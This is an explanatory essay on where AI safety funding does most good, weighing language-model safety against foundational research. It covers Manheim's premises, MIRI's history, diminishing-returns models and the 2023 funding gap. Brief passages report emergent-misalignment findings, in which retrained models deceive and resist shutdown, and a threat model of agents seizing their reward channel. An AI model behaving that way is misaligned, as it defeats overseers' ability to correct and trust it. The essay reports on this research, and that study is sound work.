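# The marginal value of AI safety funding: language-model safety or foundational research

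## Two kinds of safety research and the argument about funding them

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious unintended harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means building systems that reliably pursue the goals people intended, even in situations their makers didn't foresee. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work. They can pay people to study and secure the language models now in use, or to work out, with mathematics and careful argument, how capable agents and learning systems behave in general. Researchers and funders disagree about where an additional dollar or researcher would do more good.

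In July 2023 David Manheim, a policy researcher, published a short argument for supporting the mathematical and conceptual side of AI safety research. Most of the later dispute is about one or another of his premises. He wrote for people who already knew the field, so this section first explains some vocabulary and a little history.

### What the researchers do

A large language model is a program trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Language-model safety is research that tests, explains or improves the safety of existing models, mostly by experiment.

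Research on "emergent misalignment" is a good example. Researchers take a model that behaves acceptably, train it further on a single narrow antisocial task, and then ask it about other things. They have found that the retrained model can deceive people, resist shutdown, give harmful advice and voice extremist sympathies, although nobody trained it to do any of this. Because the model exists and can be questioned, researchers with access to it can test whether a proposed remedy lowers the rate of bad answers.

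Foundational research is mathematical and conceptual work on agents, learning and oversight that is not tied to a particular current model. Work on oversight includes attempts to prove that a given way of supervising an AI system would guarantee good behaviour if the supervisors had enough data and computing power. The best-known branch of foundational research is agent foundations, the study of what rational, goal-directed agents are and how they reason, decide and change.

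One problem from that branch is called naturalized induction. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way of learning from experience. A predictor receives a stream of bits from its environment, one at a time, and predicts the next. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate, and it favors shorter programs. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2 to the power of −*n*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards programs that predict wrongly and bases its next prediction on the rest, according to their weights. No real computer could run this procedure in full, but it gives an exact standard for good prediction.

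Solomonoff's predictor, however, is outside the world and interacts with it only through the stream of bits. A real AI system is a program running on a machine inside the world it is trying to understand. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how the induction problem changes in that case, including which possible environments contain the program, how much weight each should get, and how to score the result. They also saw a related safety problem. In 2000, Marcus Hutter had extended Solomonoff's setting to agents that act as well as predict, and such an agent earns reward according to what it observes. If the agent is very good at earning reward, its best strategy may be to seize control of its own observation channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

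None of this is about language models, and a solution would consist of definitions and theorems. Soares and Fallenstein defended the approach with an analogy from chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board never dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a player searches a tree of possible moves and backtracks from the bad ones. Nobody can search the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to say why a practical shortcut should be trusted. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for intelligence in general. They admitted that in many fields the applications came before the theory, but argued that certain insights should come first when mistakes can kill people.

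Theory-led empirical research falls between the two kinds. It uses experiments on real models to test or apply a mathematical theory. The usual example is singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models, including neural networks, in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. The theory suggests that learning can pass through fairly abrupt stages, and it defines a quantity that should change when a stage begins. Researchers estimate that quantity at many points in a real network's training and check whether it changes when the network's abilities do. A mismatch can count against the theory. Because of projects like this, any count that divides money or people between the two kinds of research is somewhat approximate.

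### How the field became mostly empirical

Manheim recalls that around 2013 AI safety and agent foundations were nearly the same thing. The work was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that he was wrong about this, and the institute turned to alignment in about 2003. Agent foundations became its main focus ten years later.

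Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems under conditions that no longer hold. They thought smarter-than-human AI was likely decades away. Nobody had a working design for such a system, so most of the work of aligning one could not begin, but researchers could already work on theory. They also looked for problems that few people were working on. They considered program verification crucial for very reliable software, but left it out mainly because an active community was already studying it. This is an argument about where an extra researcher does the most good, and it favoured theory partly because so few people were working on it.

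By 2016 there were rival research agendas that differed over where to start. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would divide its time about equally between agent foundations and a new agenda on machine learning. The new agenda was meant for the case in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and descended fairly directly from existing techniques, while agent foundations made no assumption about when or how AI would come. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain and later among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, led a third agenda, "Concrete problems in AI safety". It proposed starting with long-term problems that already applied to existing systems, since these were the easiest to connect to other AI researchers' work. MIRI's older principle had been to start with the least understood problems, because those would probably need the most work and were most likely to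 change the whole picture. The agendas still overlapped a good deal in subject. For example, MIRI's "informed oversight" was roughly what Amodei and Olah's group called "scalable oversight".

Most of the field came to start from existing systems. As language models improved, researchers who worried about deception could test for it in a real system instead of reasoning about an imaginary one. MIRI itself moved in 2017 to new research directions that relied heavily on engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this engineering push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The agent foundations team continued at its existing size, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

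Yudkowsky lost hope because he thought the problem needed more time than was left. His timelines, or estimates of when AI systems will match or far exceed human ability, were not long. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 group chat, someone asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could dictate it, and he first answered that he didn't know. He thought the technical problem was too hard to solve in the year or two between when the first project could build a dangerous system and when the next one could. By February 2023, according to Bankless' *Full Transcript* of a podcast interview, he was hoping for a ten-year slump in AI progress but did not predict one.

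A month later, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the capabilities of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or 30 years or more. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would take for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, to arrive. The median was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. The 30 years are a guess about safety as a whole, and the poll does not report Yudkowsky's personal estimate. Still, if both numbers are roughly right, a slow theoretical programme would finish far too late.

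This does not mean he wanted the money to go to language-model safety. MIRI's leaders thought that most of the alignment field was not working on the main difficulty, and they had grown more pessimistic that any technical alignment research would succeed in time unless governments gave researchers longer. They put policy and public communication first. Yudkowsky and Soares went further, holding that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence and should work on enhancing human cognition first. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, recorded her disagreement with the new priorities. She argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage beyond the short term, and she wanted more of it to be empirical.

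MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. A reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would stop funding the research a pause was meant to allow. A reply on behalf of MIRI (2024) said the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He and Garrabrant have since joined a new agent foundations team at an organisation called Resolution. Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, describes the team as continuing in the spirit of the old one.

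### Manheim's argument

Manheim wrote a year before the MIRI team left. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that timelines were too short for agent foundations to have a significant effect, and he called that conclusion premature at best. His reasons can be summarized as five premises.

1. Foundational research helps practical work. Many machine-learning projects on safety investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier, and Manheim expects current theory to play the same part for later experiments. Asked for examples, he mentioned research on the inner workings of neural networks, much of which responds to old worries about deceptive AI. He also mentioned research on systems that learn a goal other than the intended one, which he traced to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. A reader objected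 that the early work on both topics was hardly mathematics. Manheim replied that he had conceptual work in mind too and did not mind what people called it.

2. Long timelines are possible. Those who say that researchers must solve safety within a few years are assuming, Manheim argues, that policy and governance will fail to buy time. Short timelines also make every approach less likely to succeed. If there turns out to be more time, fundamental advances have a better chance of leading to new technical routes to safe systems.

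3. Aligning human-level AI is not the same as aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose that policy, limited deployment and human supervision keep roughly human-level systems in check. Manheim thinks this could work for some time, optimistically a decade or even two. He does not expect those measures, or alignment methods that extend today's machine learning, to control systems far above the human level, and he refers to other people's arguments on that point without rehearsing them.

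4. Language-model safety is not strongly funding-constrained. A field is funding-constrained when more money, with nothing else changed, would buy much more good work. If language-model safety were still strongly so, Manheim concedes, a dollar would achieve more there and foundational research would be a less valuable way to spend it.

5. The people likely to contribute to mathematical safety are not all equally suited to machine learning. If they were, he concedes again, their skills might be better used on machine-learning safety.

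He concludes that foundational research deserves investment even from people who consider other approaches critical in the near term. He adds that it is a fairly safe thing to fund, because it is among the safety work least likely to help anyone build more powerful AI. (One reader who did such thinking himself was less sure, and said he had held back several ideas for over a year for that very reason.)

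Manheim himself doubts that agent foundations research will make AI safe by itself within a few years, and he thinks it would be a mistake to drop or underfund the work on which the next ten years depend. In the short run, he expects theory to help indirectly, by clarifying concepts and giving other approaches some guidance. So he is asking for a share of the resources, though he does not say how large.

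Manheim uses his fourth and fifth premises to answer an objection that the first three leave open. Someone could grant that theory is useful, that there may be time for it and that superintelligence will need it, and still send the next dollar to language-model safety because that field was badly short of money. Both premises are modest as he words them. The fourth allows for some shortage of money in language-model safety, as long as the field isn't "strongly" short of it, and the fifth holds as long as some mathematicians would do worse at machine learning than at mathematics. Even if both are true, they only remove a reason for preferring language-model safety, since a field that already has a fair amount of money may still make better use of the next dollar than a field with very little.

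In the post itself, he answers both questions in one sentence: "Neither of these is the case." He doesn't say how much funders were spending on either kind of research or estimate how many good projects went unfunded, and he gives no evidence about mathematicians who had tried to move into machine learning. He was also describing the field as of July 2023.

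## Marginal value, average value and diminishing returns

Manheim's fourth premise is about what one more dollar would buy in language-model safety. Neither how much the field has already achieved nor how badly the world needs a theory of highly capable agents settles that question, though people often cite these facts to answer it.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

The marginal value of money in a field is the good that the next dollar does. The average value is all the good the field has done divided by all the money spent on it. The two can differ widely. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of a careers guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of childhood vaccination. In the 2000s, expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300, in 2025 dollars. Organisations such as Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor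 countries, have since funded most of those opportunities. The cheapest life-saving programmes today, such as antimalarial medicines, cost around $3,000 per life saved. Vaccination still has an excellent average record, but an individual donor who chose it on that basis would struggle to find anything to fund.

Total importance is different again. It is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, and a problem can be enormous without offering much to the next donor. Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance, and it is tempting to treat it as a direct measure of marginal value. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has a more careful method, which multiplies three quantities:

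- scale, the good done for each percent of the problem solved
- solvability, the percentage of the problem solved for each percent added to its resources
- neglectedness, the percentage that one extra dollar adds to those resources

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness here means only how much money or labour the problem gets, since importance has its own term. Adding 1% to a field that spends $300 million a year costs $3 million, compared with $300,000 for a field that spends $30 million. If scale and solvability were equal, the extra dollar would do ten times as much good in the smaller field.

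*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the multiplication is true by definition, however returns behave, so we can't use it alone to predict anything about future work. We also need an assumption, usually that solvability stays about the same as spending grows. And some fields are small because progress in them is hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way. Very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the task is very difficult.

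### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a funder divides a fixed sum between language-model safety and foundational research, and returns diminish in both, so each further dollar in an area achieves slightly less than the one before. At any split, moving one dollar from language-model safety to foundational research loses what the last dollar in language-model safety was achieving and gains what the next dollar in foundational research would achieve. If the gain is larger than the loss, the funder should make the move.

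Suppose a funder moves a dollar from language-model safety to foundational research because it would do more good there. Under diminishing returns, the last dollar left in language-model safety now does more good than the one that was moved, and the next dollar given to foundational research would do less. The advantage of moving money shrinks with each dollar and reaches zero when the last dollar does equal good in both areas. From there, moving money in either direction would lose more good than it gains. This equal-marginal-value rule extends to any number of areas because the same reasoning applies to every pair. An area should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar elsewhere.

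The rule requires the last dollar given to each field to do the same amount of good, but the totals can differ. One field may deserve nine tenths of the budget. Someone with $10,000 can't noticeably lower the marginal value of either field, so they should give it all to the field where the next dollar does more good. Splitting matters to funders who give enough to lower a field's marginal value.

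This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. Suppose a new theory group needs $2 million a year to employ a few people who can check each other's work, and produces almost nothing with less. The first and second $100,000 would each have almost no marginal value. A funder who considered only the next $100,000 would never start, even if the complete group would do more good than $2 million spent anywhere else. The funder therefore has to compare the complete group with the best other use of the $2 million.

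A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gave a more extreme example. When COVID emerged, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of solving the problem, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance. The commenter added that small early sums can still be worth spending when they attract more money later.

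When returns increase throughout, equal marginal values can even mark the worst split. Suppose the good done in each of two areas is the square of the millions of dollars spent there. Splitting $10 million equally makes the marginal values equal and gives 25 plus 25, or 50, but spending it all in one area gives 100. According to *Concave and convex altruism*, the usual advice to give wherever the next dollar is most cost-effective fails in cases like this. Small donors face a version of the problem, because working out where to give takes about as much effort for a small gift as for a large one. That is one reason for donor lotteries, in which several donors pool their money and a random draw decides who will research the options and choose where it goes.

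80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in most broad areas, but allows for increasing returns inside organisations and in fields with fewer than about 100 people. Agent foundations could be one of these small fields, depending on how broadly it is defined.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Returns can diminish at different rates. The most popular view is that they are logarithmic, so every doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million would achieve as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, and marginal value would be inversely proportional to the resources already spent.

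*The law of logarithmic returns* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposes that returns are roughly logarithmic in any area made up of many dissimilar problems. Its theoretical argument assumes that the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and that there is no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good solving it would do. As an invented example, suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million each and ten that cost about $100 million each. If researchers begin with the easiest, the first ten cost $10 million altogether, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group brings roughly the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before.

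Researchers don't know in advance how hard every problem is, so Cotton-Barratt also tried other ways of choosing which problems to work on. If researchers could pick the best ratio of benefit to cost every time, returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a central range. If they knew nothing about the problems and worked on all of them equally, marginal value would fall a little more slowly than it does with logarithmic returns. In one of his simulations, with 100 equally valuable problems each 5% harder than the last, marginal value fell to about a quarter as total resources rose from 200 units to 1,000. With logarithmic returns, it would have fallen to a fifth. He doubted that the difference meant much, because it came from the field running out of problems. Real fields usually open up new questions as they grow.

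A different argument applies to a single problem that is either solved or not, such as proving a famous conjecture. Often nobody knows the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating each doubling of effort within some plausible range as equally likely to contain the solution. If researchers have spent *z* without success, and the solution requires at most *y*, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose they have spent $100 million and the upper limit is $10 billion. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so another $1 million has a 1 in 460 chance of solving the problem, or about 0.2%. If they had spent $1 billion and the limit were $100 billion, another $1 million would have a tenth of that chance.

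Some evidence from actual research supports the law. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as they would under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt, who arrived at the idea independently, found the same pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, though he was unsure that a shortage of easy discoveries fully explained it. Mathematics may be a closer comparison for foundational research. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

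Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the start of a field, where returns may be better, and at the end, where they may be worse. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in young ones, where returns therefore diminished more slowly. Cotton-Barratt cautions that it is unclear how well such a count measures progress. Still, foundational AI safety research is young, so a curve fitted to mature fields could understate its gains from growth.

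### Objections to the logarithmic curve

If returns are logarithmic, problems differ less in tractability than people tend to think. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* takes as its baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Few solvable problems are that hard to make progress on, so differences in size and crowding usually matter more. This seems to favour foundational research, since a sceptic would need to show that it is much less tractable than language-model safety.

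The same piece lists exceptions, including one that may weaken the case for funding theory. A problem can be highly intractable because nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said this about time travel and teleportation, which he and his colleagues at Bell Labs did not work on despite the obvious rewards. A commenter applied the point to AI, quoting Rob Bensinger's account of MIRI's view that its people did not see a promising angle of attack on the core problem. If that is true of agent foundations, doubling the field's budget might achieve almost nothing for now. Defenders could answer that the purpose of conceptual research is to find a plan of attack.

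The logarithmic curve is also a default assumption for near-total ignorance, so a funder who knows something specific about the next project should use that knowledge. Cotton-Barratt's argument about whole fields excludes cases in which one discovery outweighs all the others, since progress would then come in a single jump. Foundational research might well be such a case, because a satisfactory theory of how to align superintelligence could be worth more than all the partial results before it.

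Donors may struggle to find anything to fund in very small fields. Another commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors, but dropped it because no organisations were working on it. Donors could in principle fund the creation of such organisations, but the commenter doubted that returns would be logarithmic during that stage.

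The opposite objection is that returns may hardly diminish. *Diminishing returns* reports Michael Dickens's argument that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) has no detectable diminishing returns. If so, a field's size would be irrelevant to funding decisions, and all the money should go to the more valuable kind of research. But failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there is none when nobody can measure output well. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of how economists estimate returns to research, says that the usual output measures are patents and total factor productivity (roughly, how much an economy produces from given labour and capital), and that choosing a measure is difficult in practice for many reasons. Neither measure would capture an advance such as a better definition of a goal-directed agent.

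How neglected a field looks also depends on how it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does beside global health. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that a crowded problem can also contain neglected approaches. Someone could describe agent foundations as a small, underfunded field or as a small part of a well-funded field, AI safety, but the choice of description doesn't change what a grant to a given researcher would achieve. Oesterheld (2020) makes a related complaint about neglectedness in general, which is that people measure the resources a cause already gets because those are easier to count, but the count is difficult to translate into the value of further resources.

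### An example with invented figures

These disagreements have large practical effects, as a small calculation can show. Suppose funders spend $300 million a year on language-model safety and $30 million a year on foundational research (both figures are invented).

We assume that the marginal value of each field is proportional to spending raised to the power −η, where η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. If η is 0, returns don't diminish. If η is 0.5, total good grows with the square root of spending, as in Wagner-Döbler's young fields. If η is 1, total good grows with the logarithm of spending. If η is 2, total good approaches a ceiling, and further money soon adds very little.

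Now let *k* be how many times as much good the next dollar would do in language-model safety if the two fields had equal budgets. A person who thinks that experiments on existing models are much more useful than theorems will choose a high *k*. Since language-model safety has ten times the budget, its marginal value has fallen by a further factor of 10 to the power η. The next dollar therefore does equal good in both fields when *k* equals 10 to the power η:

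- about 3.2 for η = 0.5
- 10 for η = 1
- 100 for η = 2

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about spending and that language-model safety is five times as valuable at equal budgets (*k* = 5), yet disagree about the next grant because they assume different values of η. If η is 0.5, the next dollar does about 1.6 times as much good in language-model safety as in foundational research. If η is 1, it does twice as much good in foundational research, and if η is 2, it does twenty times as much there.

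The calculation so far assumes that foundational research can use any amount of money at the stated rate. Suppose instead that it has only enough capable people to spend $40 million a year, and any money beyond that achieves nothing. A new donor has $50 million a year to give. If *k* is still 5, the best plans are as follows.

| η | The next dollar does more good in | Best use of the $50 million with no cap | Best use with a $40 million cap on foundational research |
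|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | language-model safety, by 1.6 times | all to language-model safety | all to language-model safety |
| 1 | foundational research, by 2 times | $33 million to foundational research, $17 million to language-model safety | $10 million to foundational research, $40 million to language-model safety |
| 2 | foundational research, by 20 times | all to foundational research | $10 million to foundational research, $40 million to language-model safety |

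With the cap, the donor in the last row sends four fifths of the money to the field where the first dollar would do one twentieth as much good. The comparison of first dollars is correct, but it applies only up to $10 million. A small donor could still follow it if others had not already used up the room under the cap.

In the logarithmic case, the donor's capped plan does only about 10% less good than the uncapped one, because the uncapped plan would have funded foundational research to the point where extra money does much less good. The capped plan still does more good than giving everything to language-model safety.

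Total spending to date may also be a better comparison than yearly budgets. 80,000 Hours notes that it is the relevant figure for a problem with a one-off solution, such as a malaria vaccine. A fast-growing field has spent less in the past, relative to its current budget, than a slow-growing one. Suppose that language-model safety had been growing by 50% a year and foundational research by 10%. By Cotton-Barratt's formula for steadily growing budgets, total spending to date would be about $900 million in language-model safety and $330 million in foundational research. The ratio, which is also the break-even *k* for logarithmic returns, would then be 2.7 instead of 10. The person who put *k* at 5 would now prefer language-model safety.

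A real funder should use different curves for the two fields if the evidence supports it. Some funders do this for individual projects. In the S-process, a grantmaking method, evaluators draw a marginal-value curve for each applicant.

### When other funders respond

In the example, everyone else's budget is fixed. In practice, another funder might have paid for the same work, or might change its plans after learning of the grant. A donor's impact is the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it.

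For research, that difference is often a matter of time, because somebody else usually does the work eventually. Cotton-Barratt notes that the average value of a field's research would be the right measure if work left undone now could never be done later. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he calculates what an extra dollar achieves when the work would otherwise be done later. If a field would spend *R* dollars in the year it solves its problem, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/*R* of a year. It also saves a dollar at the end, which its owner can use for something else.

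His simplest estimate of the benefit per dollar leaves out the saved dollar. It is

*p* × *B* ÷ (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)),

where *B* is the yearly benefit of having the solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. He tried it on nuclear fusion, with a guessed benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending reached 100 times its present level. This gave about $22 of benefit for every dollar. He thought the model's assumptions would usually put such estimates out by a factor of no more than two or three.

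One of those assumptions is that other funders do not respond to a grant. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a grant can bring in more money by convincing others that an area is worthwhile, or it can lead them to decide that the area now needs them less. He expected little response in the very short term, but thought other funders might well withdraw over the long term.

In the case above, a dollar does 2 units of good in foundational research and 1 in language-model safety. If there is a 70% chance that another funder would have paid for the theory project anyway, the value of the donor's dollar depends on what that funder does with the money instead. If the funder spends it on language-model safety, the donor's dollar is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.3 units, which is still more than the 1 unit it would do in language-model safety. If the funder spends it on something outside AI safety that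 does no comparable good, the donor's dollar is worth only 0.6 units, and language-model safety would have been the better choice.

That last comparison assumes that nobody else would have funded the language-model safety work. A donor should apply the same correction to both grants. An AI company might well have paid for a given study of its own models, since it has commercial reasons for wanting them to behave well. If both grants were equally likely to be redundant and the freed money did no good in either case, the correction would cancel out.

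A grant is worth more if it attracts other money. If a dollar to a theory group leads another donor to move 50 cents there from language-model safety, the first donor's dollar is worth 2.5 instead of 2, because the 50 cents does twice as much good there. If the 50 cents would otherwise have done nothing for safety, the dollar is worth 3. Early grants to a small field may attract more money than late grants to a large one, but it is hard to predict which grants will attract money.

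Abram Demski's time between MIRI and Resolution is an example of partial replacement. A donor who had paid his salary then would have funded his work in those months, and perhaps kept him in the field, but could not fairly have claimed credit for all his later work at Resolution.

### What follows from Manheim's fourth premise

Plentiful funding for language-model safety doesn't by itself favour foundational research. With diminishing returns, more money lowers a field's marginal value, but that value may have been very high to begin with. If returns are logarithmic, a field whose funding grows from $30 million to $300 million keeps a tenth of its former marginal value, which can still exceed the marginal value of foundational research.

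The ratio of the two budgets doesn't show which field has the higher marginal value either. If returns are logarithmic in both fields and *k* is 10, the equal-marginal-value rule recommends a budget ten times as large. Well-informed funders following the rule would have produced the same ratio as careless funders following a fashion. 80,000 Hours similarly calls neglectedness a good sign only if others are neglecting the area for bad reasons. MIRI knew agent foundations better than any other organisation, and its leaders stopped paying for it because they had lost hope in it. Anyone who thinks foundational research is a bargain has to explain why those leaders were mistaken, or why their reasons don't apply to the rest of the field.

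The premise could be true even if foundational research were a poor use of money. A donor who thought extra money would do little in either field could fund policy work, which MIRI's leaders preferred, or save the money for later. To support his conclusion, Manheim needs evidence that foundational research has good unfunded projects and people ready to work on them.

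## What it means for a field to be short of money

A field is funding-constrained, in Manheim's sense, when extra money would buy much more good work. Almost every research group would like a larger budget, but more money has this effect only if the group also has, or can quickly get, everything else the work requires. For an AI safety project, this usually means a capable researcher, an experienced mentor, computing power and access to a suitable model. A new organisation also needs a founder. Unless the donor decides alone, a grantmaker must also have time to read the proposal and check the people behind it.

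### Shortages that money can and can't relieve

Suppose a fund has $3 million and each project costs $100,000. The money would pay for 30 projects, but the fund's staff have time to approve only 20, and there are only enough mentors for 25. Another $1 million would not add any projects. Another grantmaker would allow five more, and then the fund would run out of mentors. More money would help only if the fund could approve and mentor more than 30 projects.

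Every project in this example needs the same things, so only one shortage matters at a time. Real projects have different needs, so a field can have several shortages at once. A team running large experiments may lack compute while a theorist lacks only a salary. In July 2023 a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) had heard that wealthy people were approaching a few AI safety professors, who had no good way to spend the money. Another commenter guessed that most professors were supervising as many people as they could. Other commenters thought that individuals and small projects were short of money.

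*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 survey, points out that donors often give only when they see promising projects, so a lack of good researchers can look like a lack of money. A lack of money can also look like a lack of researchers, when a field has too few because nobody paid to train them. Which shortage a funder sees also depends on its standards. A funder that supports only outstanding people will find few of them and conclude that the field is short of talent, while one with a lower bar will run out of money first.

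A commenter from the research organisation FAR AI compared the two shortages by asking whether the organisation would gain more from hiring a person who met its standard or from having that person take a well-paid job elsewhere and donate. The commenter still preferred to hire, but said the comparison had become much closer. For someone with high earning power and limited aptitude for safety research, donating might already do more good.

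Salaries and compute are the easiest things to spend money on. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking describes urging grantees to budget for more compute and for salaries that can compete for top talent. Higher pay can bring in people from outside the field, though some of it will only move researchers from one safety organisation to another. Companies can also donate compute directly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Nvidia has committed compute valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

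Access to models is harder to buy. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on the most advanced models and a lot of compute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that AI companies are doing more and more of the research on making models safe. A grant can pay for the use of a released model, but it can't make a company open an unreleased one to outsiders. Most foundational research needs neither kind of model, so it could be short only of money, people or grantmakers' attention.

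People take the longest to add. According to the 2023 survey, mentors and leaders were probably even scarcer than researchers. Becoming an experienced mentor takes more than a year, and Coefficient Giving notes that organisations need time to hire, expand and make plans. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders that, according to Manifund, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient Giving presumably considers founders scarcer than money, since it is offering this much to people who have not yet started an organisation.

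A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can spend well within a given time. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued that spending more than that could do harm. Asked to imagine $100 billion a year of public money, the commenter expected people with nominally relevant but useless projects to make up over 90% of the field. Those people would then set its standards and decide who got grants. Cancer research survives a similar problem because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no comparable check.

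Another participant replied that machine learning is also huge and largely publicly funded, yet makes progress. Experiments in machine learning give researchers feedback, and the top conferences reject about three quarters of submitted papers. The same participant conceded that the worry might be justified for theoretical alignment research. If so, funders could expand language-model safety quickly with less risk to quality than if they expanded foundational research, even if both had the same number of qualified people waiting.

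### The premise in July 2023

Manheim published his argument eight months after the field lost one of its largest funders. The FTX Future Fund got its money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to ABI, a bankruptcy-law organisation, and by June 2022 it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that they probably could not honour their commitments.

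*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the FTX fund granted about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, though some of those grants may never have reached the recipients. Over the whole year, Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $73 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. So more than a quarter of the four funders' total came from the FTX fund, which then collapsed. The FTX money had also encouraged people to start projects and enter the field, and after the collapse many of them applied to the remaining funders.

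*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* came out in the same month as Manheim's post and seemed to contradict his fourth premise. For several years, grantmakers had said they had money left over after funding everything they found promising. According to the post on grantmaking, which relied mostly on word of mouth, they had become short of money within the previous month or two.

Soon afterwards the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, published figures. Linch (2023), one of its managers, wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, with $6 million for grants and $200,000 for running costs. The fund expected about $700,000 from individual donors, and Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for each dollar they gave. That would bring the total to $2.1 million, leaving a shortfall of $4.1 million, about two thirds of the budget. Lawrence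 Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the fund, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them but expected it could afford far fewer.

Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many would go to people who had just finished a research training programme and wanted to continue their projects. But he was unsure about the value of anything beyond roughly $2 million. In EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (2023), another manager discussed an old $200,000 grant to a forecasting company and wrote that the sum was arguably much more costly than it had been a year earlier, because so much other money had disappeared.

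By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. Linch then judged it "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months, though it could still have made good grants with more money. Manheim had made almost exactly the same claim about language-model safety in July.

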